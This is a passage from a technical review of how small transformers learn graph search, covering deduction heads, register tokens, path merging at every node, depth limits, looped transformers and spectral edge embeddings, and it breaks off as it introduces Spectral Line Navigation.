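Linear probes support this account of layer 1. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. At the end node of an edge, the score for identifying the whole edge rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the starting node, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because that position has no access to the next token. The score for identifying the goal from positions in the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

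The heads that do the climbing are the deduction heads mentioned earlier. Each one completes the pattern

$$[A][B]\ \ldots\ [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

so when the last position holds B, the head finds the edge from A to B and copies A. Many language models contain a similar component called an induction head, which completes $[A][B] \ldots [A]$ with $[B]$. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, while a deduction head copies what came before. A deduction head depends on layer 1 having put both nodes of an edge in one place, where it can match on B and copy A.

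If $\pi(v)$ is the parent of node $v$, and $\pi^{k}$ means taking the parent $k$ times, then the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node

$$\pi^{\ell-1}(G)$$

to the last position. Layer 1 writes the goal itself and layer 6 can write the node five edges above it, which is the limit of $L-1$ edges for a network with $L$ layers.

The climb also has to stop at the root. If the root is four edges above the goal, layer 5 reaches it, and the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that positions close to the end of the path attend to themselves once there is nothing left to climb. They suggested that the feed-forward networks detect this, but did not test it. It is also unclear how the network picks C from the nodes it has collected. The child-and-leaf rule may help, since C is the only node in the chain that is a child of A.

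### Swapping the heads' outputs

Brinkmann and colleagues could check the first two layers directly from the weights. By combining a head's query and key weights with the embeddings, they calculated which positions or tokens the head would match. The head in layer 1 matches the end node of each edge with the position just before it. The head in layer 2 matches the goal with the end node of the same name. This method stops working in later layers because the feed-forward networks between layers change the vectors.

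The main evidence for the later layers is causal scrubbing. In each layer, the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance, which is strong evidence that each head writes the hypothesized node.

When the goal is more than five edges away, the hypothesis mostly holds for the first four layers but fails in layers 5 and 6, the last two. Swapping the outputs there made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so the heads in those layers must do something else on these longer paths.

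The team also applied a method much like the Tuned Lens and showed the results for four trees with path lengths between 5 and 13. The pictures help illustrate the climb, but four examples add little to the scrubbing results.

### Storing stretches of path in register tokens

While the last position climbs from the goal, other positions climb from other nodes. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The network doesn't need their original content and uses them as working memory. Some are separators, which never held anything useful, and others hold the starting nodes of edges, which layer 1 has already copied elsewhere.

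Suppose the path from the start S to the goal Z is S, T, U, V, W, X, Y, Z. Its seven edges are too many for the last position to climb alone. The table shows, in simplified form, how one register token could help. It does not record an actual run.

| Layer | Last position adds | Register token adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z, the goal | W |
| 2 | Y | V |
| 3 | X | U |
| 4 | W | T |

After layer 4, both positions have climbed three edges, and both hold W. If the last position now copies the contents of the register token, it has an unbroken chain from Z up to T. T is a child of S, so it is the right first step. In this step, called path merging, the last position covers three edges in one layer because the register token has already climbed them.

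Actual runs are less tidy. In one of the three worked examples with a nine-edge path in the paper's appendix, the path is 8, 14, 12, 3, 11, 15, 4, 13, 2, 9. The first step, 14, is eight edges above the goal, 9. After layer 4, the last position should hold 9, 2, 13 and 4, and merging in one more three-edge stretch only gets it to 3. Two merges could cover the distance to 14. The researchers found two register tokens that mattered to the prediction by blocking the last position from attending to them in the last two layers.

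Another of the nine-edge examples has only one register token highlighted, so a second merge seems less likely there. Both positions may instead climb a fourth edge in layer 5 and merge in layer 6, since two four-edge climbs would together reach exactly the node needed. The published experiments don't settle this.

The register tokens start climbing from nodes that have little to do with the goal. Across 1,000 trees, each register token mostly started from the same node. For example, position 36 usually started from node 6, and started elsewhere only if node 6 came later in the prompt or was a leaf. Nearly all of this climbing happens at positions before the goal, so it cannot depend on the goal. The network works out many stretches of path in advance, and whether one of them fits the route to the goal depends partly on luck.

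In the first of two tests of the register tokens, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the stored stretch of path from each token after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.8%. They had used the attention weights to work out what each stretch should be, so the result mainly confirms that the nodes a head attended to are still readable afterwards, but does not show that the network uses them.

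The second test was activation patching. At forks where the network had to choose between children, the researchers replaced the contents of the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree. They ran this ten times with 1,000 samples each and measured the change in logit difference. Patching had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

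This fits the limit of five edges well. A climb of five edges should be enough for a goal six edges away, because the answer is one edge below the current position. The network doesn't seem to make full use of the last edge, perhaps because there is no later layer to check the result of layer 6.

The patching shows that the network's predictions depend on what the register tokens contain, and the probe shows that these tokens contain stretches of path. This makes path merging a plausible explanation, but neither test shows the merging itself. Maltoni and Ferrara, who later retrained the network, say in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) that the mechanism that joins the stretches is still not fully understood. The original paper also found that the predictions did not depend only on the register tokens.

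*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes the number of layers as the main bottleneck for reasoning that a model does not write out. The register tokens suggest that a network can partly get around this by working at many positions at once. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that, in theory, $L$ attention layers that match tokens at all positions in parallel can cover a maximum of between roughly $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$ steps, depending on the order of the prompt. For six layers, the maximum is between about 32 and 243 steps, well above the 15 edges of the longest possible path in a 16-node tree.

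### The rule of thumb in the last two layers

If no stored stretch connects the goal to the current position, the network can still make a good guess with the child-and-leaf rule. The linear probes suggest that the last two layers compute this rule. The F1 score for reading the current node's children from the last position was 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The scores for identifying which children are leaves were similar, at 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6.

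Brinkmann and colleagues worked out how the heads produce the rule. In both layers, the head at the last position attends to every edge except those that start at the current node. This has three effects on the logits:

- Each of these edges lowers the logit of its end node.
- Each of these edges raises the logit of its starting node.
- Each node already in the path lowers its own logit.

The table applies this to the six-edge graph, with A as the current node. For simplicity, it gives every effect the same size, which won't be exactly true in the network.

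| Node | As the end of an edge | As the start of an edge | As part of the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| F | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

B and C have the highest logits because the head ignores the edges A→B and A→C, so nothing lowers their logits. A dead-end child of A would score 0, below B and C but above the other leaves. The network is therefore likely to make a legal move and avoid an immediate dead end.

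This is only a guess because nothing in the table depends on the goal. In this simplified version, B even ranks above C, as it does under the cruder rule described earlier. In a graph this small, the deduction heads would reach the answer anyway.

The rule works on long paths because they leave few nodes for wrong branches. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so a wrong turn usually leads straight to a leaf. The rule fails only if the other two nodes form a chain. Paths of medium length leave room for longer wrong branches, which the rule cannot distinguish from the right one. Maltoni and Ferrara found that early in training, after two passes through the data, their network did worst on paths of medium length. They attributed this to the larger number of forks in those trees.

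The three nine-edge examples in the appendix are useful for the same reason. In each, the root leads to one chain of nine edges and another of six. Both children of the root have exactly one child, so the rule doesn't help with the first step and the network needs another way to choose.

The researchers then repeated the causal scrubbing with the rule taken into account. They left unchanged whatever the heads in layers 5 and 6 read from the register tokens and from the end nodes of edges, and swapped the rest. The model kept most of its performance, now on paths of all lengths. This suggests that the researchers haven't missed any other important source of information in the last two layers. But it is weaker evidence than the first scrubbing result, because the test left those inputs unchanged and so didn't check what they contain.

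The heads in the last two layers sometimes climb the tree, sometimes collect stretches of path from register tokens, and sometimes apply the child-and-leaf rule. A single head can't do all three fully at once because its attention weights must sum to one. It is not yet clear what determines which of these a head mostly does on a given tree.

For goals up to five edges away, the network does search in the sense used here. It also meets the looser definition of Sheshadri and colleagues, who count any iterative procedure for choosing an action that leads to a goal. Beyond five edges, a correct answer could come from a merged chain or a lucky guess, and test accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Guesses would probably fail more often on larger trees, but the trained network cannot be run on them because it has tokens for only 16 nodes.

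### Retraining the network

Maltoni and Ferrara retrained the network with the published code and data and found two problems. First, the original paper says its accuracy figure counts exact paths, but according to Maltoni and Ferrara, the code counts correct tokens, which is more lenient. If each token were right 99.7% of the time and errors were independent, only about 98% of eight-step paths would be completely right. In practice this matters little, because their retrained network got 99.9% of complete paths right.

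The second problem is more serious. The paper describes the trees as a uniform random sample of all binary trees with 16 nodes, but the program built the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. As a result, every edge that started at a node off the correct path led to a higher-numbered node. Any edge to a lower-numbered node therefore had to start on the correct path, and a network could learn to look for such edges instead of climbing the tree.

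Maltoni and Ferrara showed that a network can exploit this bias. They removed one edge from the tree and trained the same kind of network to answer, yes or no, whether the root was still connected to the goal. It reached 80 to 90% accuracy on the biased trees, but only 50 to 60% after they removed the bias.

The bias does not seem to explain the results on the original task, though. Their 99.9% comes from trees without it, and they report that their experiments confirmed the earlier findings. The original study also includes some trees without the bias, such as a nine-edge example with an edge from node 10 to node 0, neither of which is on the correct path.

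The new network also didn't use separate tokens for the two ends of an edge. Brinkmann and colleagues had listed the use of such tokens as a limitation, since ordinary language doesn't mark words this way. The network can evidently distinguish the two roles by the order of the tokens.

Maltoni and Ferrara mostly inspected attention and activations without changing them. Their work is a good check on whether the network learns the task and whether the same patterns appear, but the causal evidence for deduction heads and register tokens still comes from one trained network. Another training run might not produce exactly the same mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research on networks that do modular addition, in which small changes to the training set-up led to quite different algorithms.

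Maltoni and Ferrara also tried a network with only two layers and no feed-forward networks. Two layers allow a climb of only one edge, and after 50 passes through the data the network found the full path for only 54% of trees. But when they had it write the path from the goal up to the root, it reached 99.7% after two passes. Every step in that direction is a single climb, so the network can write down each parent and then continue from it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a single layer can be enough for this. The six-layer network needs its depth because it has to write the path from the root down to the goal, so it must do the climbing before it writes anything.

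### Other graphs and other edge orders

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* argues that trees largely remove the need for real search, because a tree has at most one path between two nodes. If a node had several parents, a deduction head would find several matching edges, as with the extra edge D→F in the earlier example.

A little evidence suggests that networks learn something similar on such graphs. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a network with four heads per layer to find shortest paths in strongly connected graphs, where every node can be reached from every other. In the first three layers, they found heads that copied the goal, attended to edges leading into it, and then attended to edges one step further back. Some positions also attended to edges leading forwards, which the researchers had not seen in the tree network. They relied mostly on attention patterns and did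 not work out how the network chooses between several routes.

The order of the edge list matters too. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network on shuffled lists but analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves to the root, so each edge comes before the edge above it. Since a position can read only what comes before it, the positions inside most edges cannot climb the tree. This probably explains why the register tokens in the worked examples are all near the end of the list or just after it, where they can read most of the tree.

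When the edges are listed in other orders, part of the path up the tree can be traced at the edges' own positions. In one tree, Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the edge from 14 to 10, which was listed after the edges above it. The position of node 10 attended to the edge from 7 to 14 in the second layer and to the edge from 8 to 7 in the third, apparently gathering information about the node's ancestors regardless of the goal. They called this edge backtracking. It disappeared when they listed the leaves first, although the network still found the right path.

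A shuffled list lies between these extremes, because some edges come after the ones above them and others don't. The network probably uses a different mixture of register tokens and edge positions for each order. In preliminary observations of other orders, Brinkmann and colleagues saw similar mechanisms with different register tokens, but they did not study this in detail. If every position could read the whole list, the order would no longer restrict which edges can climb. Saparov and colleagues found that networks of this kind can merge paths at every node at once.

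## Can a transformer search from every node at once?

In the network Brinkmann and colleagues studied, a few register tokens store stretches of path that might be useful. Saparov and colleagues trained networks in which every node of the graph seems to store such a stretch. This lets a network cover long distances in few layers, and it also works on graphs that are not trees.

This is the task introduced earlier, in which the network receives a directed acyclic graph, a start and a goal, and outputs only the next node. Some graphs have more than one route, so any next node on a path to the goal counts as correct. The team measures difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

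The main network has six layers with one attention head each, and every position can attend to the whole prompt. A prompt has 128 tokens, enough for graphs of up to 41 nodes and lookaheads of up to 20. The paper gives the hidden dimension as 16, but the residual stream is probably wider, because each of the 128 positions has its own slot in the input vector. The team generated new graphs throughout training, 883 million in all, and filtered out any that matched a test graph.

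### Three kinds of training graph

The same network learned very different things depending on how the team generated its training graphs. The simplest generator, which the paper calls naïve, lines the nodes up from left to right and gives each node one to four parents from those to its left. It then shuffles the names and picks a start and a goal at random. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur.

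The second generator produces star graphs, in which several chains of equal length meet at the start and the goal is the end of one of them. The third produces what the team calls balanced graphs. It makes every lookahead equally common and tries to remove the cues that a shortcut could use:

1. It picks a lookahead $L$ and builds a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal.
2. It attaches one or more other chains of $L$ or $L+1$ edges to the start, so the wrong branches are at least as long as the right one.
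3. It adds a chain of random length that leads into the start. Without this chain, the start would always be the only node with no parent.
4. It adds further nodes with up to three parents and three children each, and tends to connect them to nodes that already have many edges.

The child-and-leaf rule helps little on such a graph because the main branches differ in length by at most one edge. The table shows how often each network picked a correct next node. The last network trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12.

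| Training graphs | Naïve test | Star test | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

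The first network scores 99% on new graphs of the kind it trained on, so it would have looked excellent on an ordinary test set. But on balanced graphs its accuracy drops sharply between lookaheads 4 and 5. From lookahead 5 on, it does about as well as picking a branch at random, which would be right roughly one time in four at lookahead 5. Its accuracy even rises from 43% at lookahead 13 to 51% at lookahead 14, as one would expect from guessing, because 41 nodes have room for three branches of 13 edges but only two of 14.

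Saparov and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rarity of longer lookaheads in the naïve training graphs. The star-trained network, by contrast, handles balanced graphs but gets only 65% on naïve ones, perhaps because no node in its training graphs had more than one parent.

The team also trained separate networks on the same problems written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". These networks had to continue a proof instead of a path. Training went much the same way, so the results don't seem to depend on the edge-list format.

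### Merging paths at every node

How can six layers handle a lookahead of 20? If the network climbed one edge per layer, it could cover only five edges. Saparov and colleagues propose that each node's position stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, the position reads from a node at the far end of its set and adds that node's set to its own. If $R_\ell(v)$ is the set stored for node $v$ after layer $\ell$, then

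$$R_\ell(v) = R_{\ell-1}(v) \cup R_{\ell-1}(u), \qquad u \in R_{\ell-1}(v)$$

where $u$ is the node it reads from. This is the path merging described earlier, but carried out at every node at once.

In this example, nine nodes form a chain, A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I, with the start at A and the goal at I. The table tracks the set stored for A.

| Layer | Where the new part comes from | Set for A afterwards | Reach in edges |
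|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The edge A→B | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | The set for B | A to C | 2 |
| 3 | The set for C | A to E | 4 |
| 4 | The set for E | A to I | 8 |

The last merge is possible because E's set has grown at the same rate as A's. It contains E and F after layer 1, E to G after layer 2, and E to I after layer 3, so A's set extends by four edges when A reads from E. After $\ell$ layers the reach is $2^{\ell-1}$ edges, or 32 edges for six layers. Climbing one edge per layer from I back to A would take nine layers.

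The network also has to use these sets to choose the next step. If A has several children, the fact that A can reach I doesn't determine which child to choose. The sets can also run backwards, so that each node stores the nodes that can reach it. The only children of A in the backward set for I would be those that lead to the goal, and the last position could compare that set with A's children. The paper allows for both directions.

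A chain is also the easiest case. If a node's set has far ends on two branches, reading from one of them extends the set only along that branch. To double the reach in every direction, the head must attend to several sources.

The theoretical construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* works similarly. It doesn't reach as far as the chain example because its first layers gather each node's neighbours before the doubling begins. The paper also proves that training can find a search method, but only for a two-layer network that follows a depth-first search one step at a time. It leaves open whether training would find the doubling method, a question for experiments such as those by Saparov and colleagues.

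### How many layers does search need?

The doubling fits an earlier theoretical result about depth. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can determine whether a graph is connected using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. They contrast this with graph neural networks, which pass information only along the graph's edges and need far more layers. In a transformer, A can read from E directly, although no edge joins them.

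For directed graphs, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that $d$ layers are enough to decide whether one node can reach another in any graph with up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

nodes. Two more layers therefore double the size of graph that the network can handle. The formula calls for 31 layers for a graph of 41 nodes, yet the network of Saparov and colleagues manages with six. There is no contradiction here. The theorem guarantees a correct answer on every graph, and its 20 extra layers come from the way the proof builds the network. In a simplified transformer the reach can even triple with each layer, according to Ye, Fu and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*.

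It is less certain that depth *must* grow with graph size. *Let Me Think!* (2025) sets out the argument that fixed-depth circuits can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists commonly conjecture that such circuits cannot decide whether two nodes are connected, but nobody has proved it.

The logarithmic depth requirement applies to networks whose width grows more slowly than the number of nodes. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) examines how much width a constant-depth network needs for different graph problems. These results describe what happens as graphs grow without limit, so they don't set a firm minimum depth or width for a graph of 41 nodes.

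### Rebuilding the computation for one prompt

To find out whether their networks really merge paths, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs which attention operations led to a particular answer. An attention operation here means one position reading from another in one layer. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the prompt and record all attention weights, activations and logits.
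2. In the last layer, change each attention weight at the last position, one at a time. Set it first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the logit of the network's answer by more than 0.4, mark the operation as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and mark the operations that affect either the answer or the important operations in the last layer.
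4. For each important operation, use activation patching to find which parts of the prompt it depends on. This means replacing a node's name with an unused one, or erasing the information about a position, and checking whether the match between query and key changes.
5. Starting from the first layer, keep an operation only if earlier operations could have supplied everything it depends on. Then drop any that do not lead to the output.

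Step 2 tests large weights as well as zero because the heads sometimes attend to every token except one, and the token they skip carries the information.

The result is a diagram of the computation for a single prompt. Unlike causal scrubbing, this method does not require the researcher to guess the algorithm first. But it takes a lot of compute, because a six-layer network has nearly 100,000 attention weights on a 128-token prompt, and the number of forward passes grows with the square of the prompt length.

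The team then discarded every operation in each diagram except path merges and copies from nodes connected to the start or the goal. They call a prompt "explained" if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token to the last position. In the six-edge graph from earlier, with the goal G, information about A, C, F and G would all have to reach the last position this way.

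### How much does "explained" prove?

In the network trained on the full range of balanced graphs, the method explained 92% to 99% of prompts at each lookahead from 1 to 19. But it rarely found path merging in an untrained network with random weights, where it explained 5% of naïve graphs, 5% of graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others.

A random network is a weak control, though, because it has no learned structure. A network that has learned something else would be a stronger one, and the naïve-trained network comes close to this at longer lookaheads, where it mostly guesses. The next table compares accuracy with the share of prompts explained. It also includes the share of merges that were "maximal", meaning they joined the largest sets available at that layer.

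| Training graphs | Lookahead | Accuracy | Explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 4 | 93% | 97% | 47% |
| Naïve | 5 | 26% | 88% | 23% |
| Naïve | 10 | 33% | 52% | 23% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 1 | 100% | 76% | 69% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% | 78% |
| Balanced | 19 | 98% | 92% | 86% |

At lookahead 5, the naïve-trained network answers about a quarter of prompts correctly, yet the method counts 88% of prompts as explained. Even if all the correct answers are among the explained prompts, about 62% of prompts are explained but answered incorrectly. A prompt can therefore meet the criterion when the network has not found the route.

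This can happen because the criterion requires only that information about each node on the correct path reaches the last position, not that the network uses it to choose its answer. A network could collect the stretches near the start and the goal without linking them. The criterion also doesn't cover the wrong branches.

At lookahead 1, the mismatch is reversed. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 is always right, but the method explains only 76% of its answers. The goal is a child of the start in these graphs, so the network may just copy the goal to the output.

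Saparov and colleagues say that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some examples. The sorting step would tend to hide these, since it discards every operation that doesn't fit the two accepted types. The possibility is worth taking seriously because the last two layers of Brinkmann and colleagues' network compute the child-and-leaf rule alongside the backward chaining. A stricter test would be to disable every operation except the path merges and measure how often the network still gives the right answer.

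The accuracy figures remain the best evidence that the network joins stretches of path. At lookahead 20, the network trained on balanced data was right 97% of the time. Following one edge per layer would cover only about ten edges, even if the network worked from both ends. The network also solved essentially all of the star graphs, whose branches are identical in length and shape, so counting edges would not help.

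### Longer routes than in training

The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 scores 99% at lookahead 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16. From 17 onwards it scores about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two branches. Saparov and colleagues describe this as generalising to 13 and 14 but no further, although the decline is gradual and the network still does better than guessing at 15 and 16.

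With maximal merges, six layers could reach 32 edges, so this network stops well short of what its depth allows. The team attributes this to training, which doesn't reward maximal merges. A network can solve every training problem by extending its reach to 1, 2, 4 and 8 edges, then adding only six more to reach 14. In this network, 65% to 80% of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead.

The explanation is reasonable, but the share of maximal merges does not predict where a network fails. In the naïve-trained network, the share halves between lookaheads 4 and 5, just as accuracy collapses. But in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, the share stays between 77% and 80% from lookahead 13 to 19, while accuracy falls from 99% to 50%.

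### Larger graphs and larger models

The mechanism becomes harder to learn as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing maximum size, up to about 50 nodes, with 14 random initializations for each size. The fraction of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy within 236 million examples fell to almost zero as the graphs grew.

Eight layers of maximal merging would reach 128 edges, so the network had enough layers to represent a solution, but training rarely found one. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training. The six-layer network that mastered 41-node graphs saw nearly four times as many examples, in larger batches.

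To test whether larger networks learn more reliably, the team fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and trained networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, four runs at each size. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it and solve the task. Networks closer to current language models, with rotary position embeddings and attention only to earlier tokens, had the same trouble with larger graphs and benefited no more from extra parameters.

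*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) independently reports that fewer training runs succeed as graphs get larger. It also notes that balanced graphs are closely related to star graphs, which suggests that the same difficulty may be present in both sets of experiments. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would behave differently, and name curricula and looped transformers as possible remedies, both of which later papers have examined.

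### Do easy problems teach the hard ones?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, argue that the balanced graphs contain a curriculum. Because every lookahead is equally common, a network can first learn to look one step ahead and then extend the same computation. To remove the curriculum, they trained each network on star graphs of a single depth and gave it no credit for partial progress.

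Under these conditions an eight-layer network learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and adding layers, width or attention heads did not help. It first learned to output a neighbour of the start, then either learned the whole procedure or memorised its training graphs. In the successful runs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the start, which suggests backward chaining.

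The curriculum may not fully explain the sharp contrast with a lookahead of 20, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues' network could read only earlier tokens, and it had a limited set of graphs that it could memorise. Easy problems alone can't be enough either, because the naïve training graphs contain plenty of them and the network trained on those graphs still failed at lookaheads of 5 and above.

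A model trained on shorter problems can solve longer ones that it could not have learned to solve by training on them directly. Xu and colleagues report that large language models fine-tuned on five-step problems also solved some problems of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. This resembles the increase from 12 to 14 in Saparov and colleagues' network.

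*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more positive result in a different setting. A transformer trained on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2 can search deeper trees, but it explores them one move at a time, so no single forward pass has to search all the way to the goal.

### Running the same layer more often

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a harder graph without new weights. This suits path merging, since every merge is the same operation. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a single-layer construction that joins all known stretches of path in each loop. The construction needs $1 + \lceil \log_2 D \rceil$ loops, where $D$ is the number of edges in the longest shortest path between connected nodes. The nine-node chain has $D = 8$, so it needs four loops,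 the same as the number of layers in the example.

Training does not necessarily produce such a clean rule. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a looped network to identify which pairs of nodes are connected, using three loops and separate chains of four nodes. On chains of 16 nodes, the network answered perfectly with six loops but made errors with fewer or more.

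Their network is simple enough to describe with one equation. After $t$ loops, its table of connections between all $N$ nodes is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right)$$

Here $P$ describes one small random step along the edges, $E$ is a table whose entries are all $1/N$, and $\gamma$ is a number that depends on the learned weights. Each loop triples the number of steps. Three loops make 27 steps, enough to get from one end of a 16-node chain to the other, but so little of the signal arrives that the network misses the connection.

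With too many loops, the network begins to output connections that don't exist, because training usually leaves $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The second term shrinks as loops are added, and the table moves towards $E$, in which every node looks equally connected to every other. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, for example, the factor in front of that term would be 0.88 after three loops and 0.03 after six. Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work.

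The model is much simpler than an ordinary transformer. It has no feed-forward network or softmax, and it learns from the correct answer for every pair of nodes. It still shows how a network can learn a rule that is good enough for its training graphs but slightly wrong everywhere else. The merges in the six-layer network were similarly only as long as training required.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports a more favourable case. Its looped network was trained on knowledge-graph problems with inputs up to length 12, and at length 15 the researchers could still recover the intermediate state of the computation every time. In this task the network seems to follow one relation after another, so the result is more about following long chains of lookups than choosing between branches.

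Longer routes also appear to be harder than unfamiliar maps. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to find shortest paths, then tested them separately on new maps and on longer routes. The models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on routes longer than those in training. The researchers attribute the failure to instability when a model applies the same procedure repeatedly.

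## Can a model find short routes by measuring distance instead of searching?

Knowing which nodes can reach the goal is enough to find a route, but not always the shortest one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a small example with the edges u→v, u→g and v→g, where g is the goal. Starting from u, a network that only checks reachability may go through v and take two steps instead of one. To find the shortest route reliably, it needs some measure of distance.

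One way for a network to measure distance is to place every node or edge in a space where those a few edges apart in the graph are also close together. The network can then move greedily, taking whichever step looks closest to the goal without working out the rest of the route. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in networks that receive a new graph in every prompt. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rule in a network trained on a single fixed graph.

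### Shortest paths with two layers

Cohen and colleagues used connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. A path can follow an edge in either direction, and the graphs can contain loops. The team drew about one million training problems and 500,000 test problems from about 12 million different graphs, balancing the path lengths as evenly as possible. No test graph has the same structure as a training graph.

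The prompt lists the edges, each written as its two nodes followed by a marker token, and then the nodes, the start and the goal. The team shuffled the edges and renamed the nodes each time a problem came up in training. The networks have two layers, vectors of 512 numbers, and one, two, four or eight attention heads per layer. They reached 99.42% accuracy on the test set. The paper says one-layer networks could not learn the task, but gives no figures for them.

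A two-layer network could cover only one edge by climbing one edge per layer, as the deduction heads do, or two edges by merging paths at every node. But the longest paths are easier than they look, because a shortest path of nine nodes leaves only one other node in the graph, so there are few chances to take a wrong turn. This may be why the networks did slightly worse on paths of four to eight nodes than on the longest ones.

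The networks first learned paths with a single edge, and then their accuracy on all longer paths rose at the same time. If they had traced edges one by one, they would probably have learned three-node paths before six-node ones.

### Which edges the second layer reads

Cohen and colleagues found two kinds of attention head in the second layer. One attends to the markers of edges at the current node, and the other to the markers of edges at the goal. They scaled the attention weights so that the largest in each problem is 1. In the four-head network, the first kind gave an average weight of 0.75 to edges at the current node and 0.03 to other edges. The second kind gave 0.87 to edges at the goal and 0.04 to other edges. The head for the current node also paid less attention to the edge the network had just used, which may help the network avoid turning back.

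The division is less sharp in the two-head network. The one-head network can't split the two jobs between heads in its second layer, but it still learned the task, so a single head can apparently do both.

If the second layer reads only the edges at the two ends of the remaining route, the markers must already contain information about how far apart those edges are. Cohen and colleagues looked for this information in the markers' vectors after the first layer, and compared the vectors with the coordinates that a standard method assigns to the parts of a graph.

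### Coordinates for the edges

The comparison uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph. Two nodes of the line graph are joined if the original edges share a node. Its normalised Laplacian is a table with a row and a column for each original edge, and the entries

$$\bar{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are joined} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

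where $d_i$ is the number of other edges that edge $i$ touches.

An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per edge, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to give neighbouring edges similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector depends only on the degrees $d_i$. A spectral embedding skips that eigenvector and uses each edge's entries in the next $k$ eigenvectors as the edge's coordinates. The first of these $k$ eigenvectors, which has the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, is called the Fiedler vector.

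Take a graph with five nodes and the edges A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, which is a triangle with a tail. Its Fiedler vector has the eigenvalue 0.566 and gives each edge one coordinate:

| Edge | Touches | Degree in the line graph | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A–C, B–C | 2 | 0.461 |
| A–C | A–B, B–C, C–D | 3 | 0.245 |
| B–C | A–B, A–C, C–D | 3 | 0.245 |
| C–D | A–C, B–C, D–E | 3 | −0.491 |
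| D–E | C–D | 1 | −0.653 |

The far side of the triangle is at one end of the scale and the tip of the tail is at the other. The signs are arbitrary because reversing all of them leaves the distances unchanged.

### Spectral Line Navigation

Cohen and colleagues turned these observations into a path-finding method that runs without the network, which they call Spectral Line Navigation (SLN):

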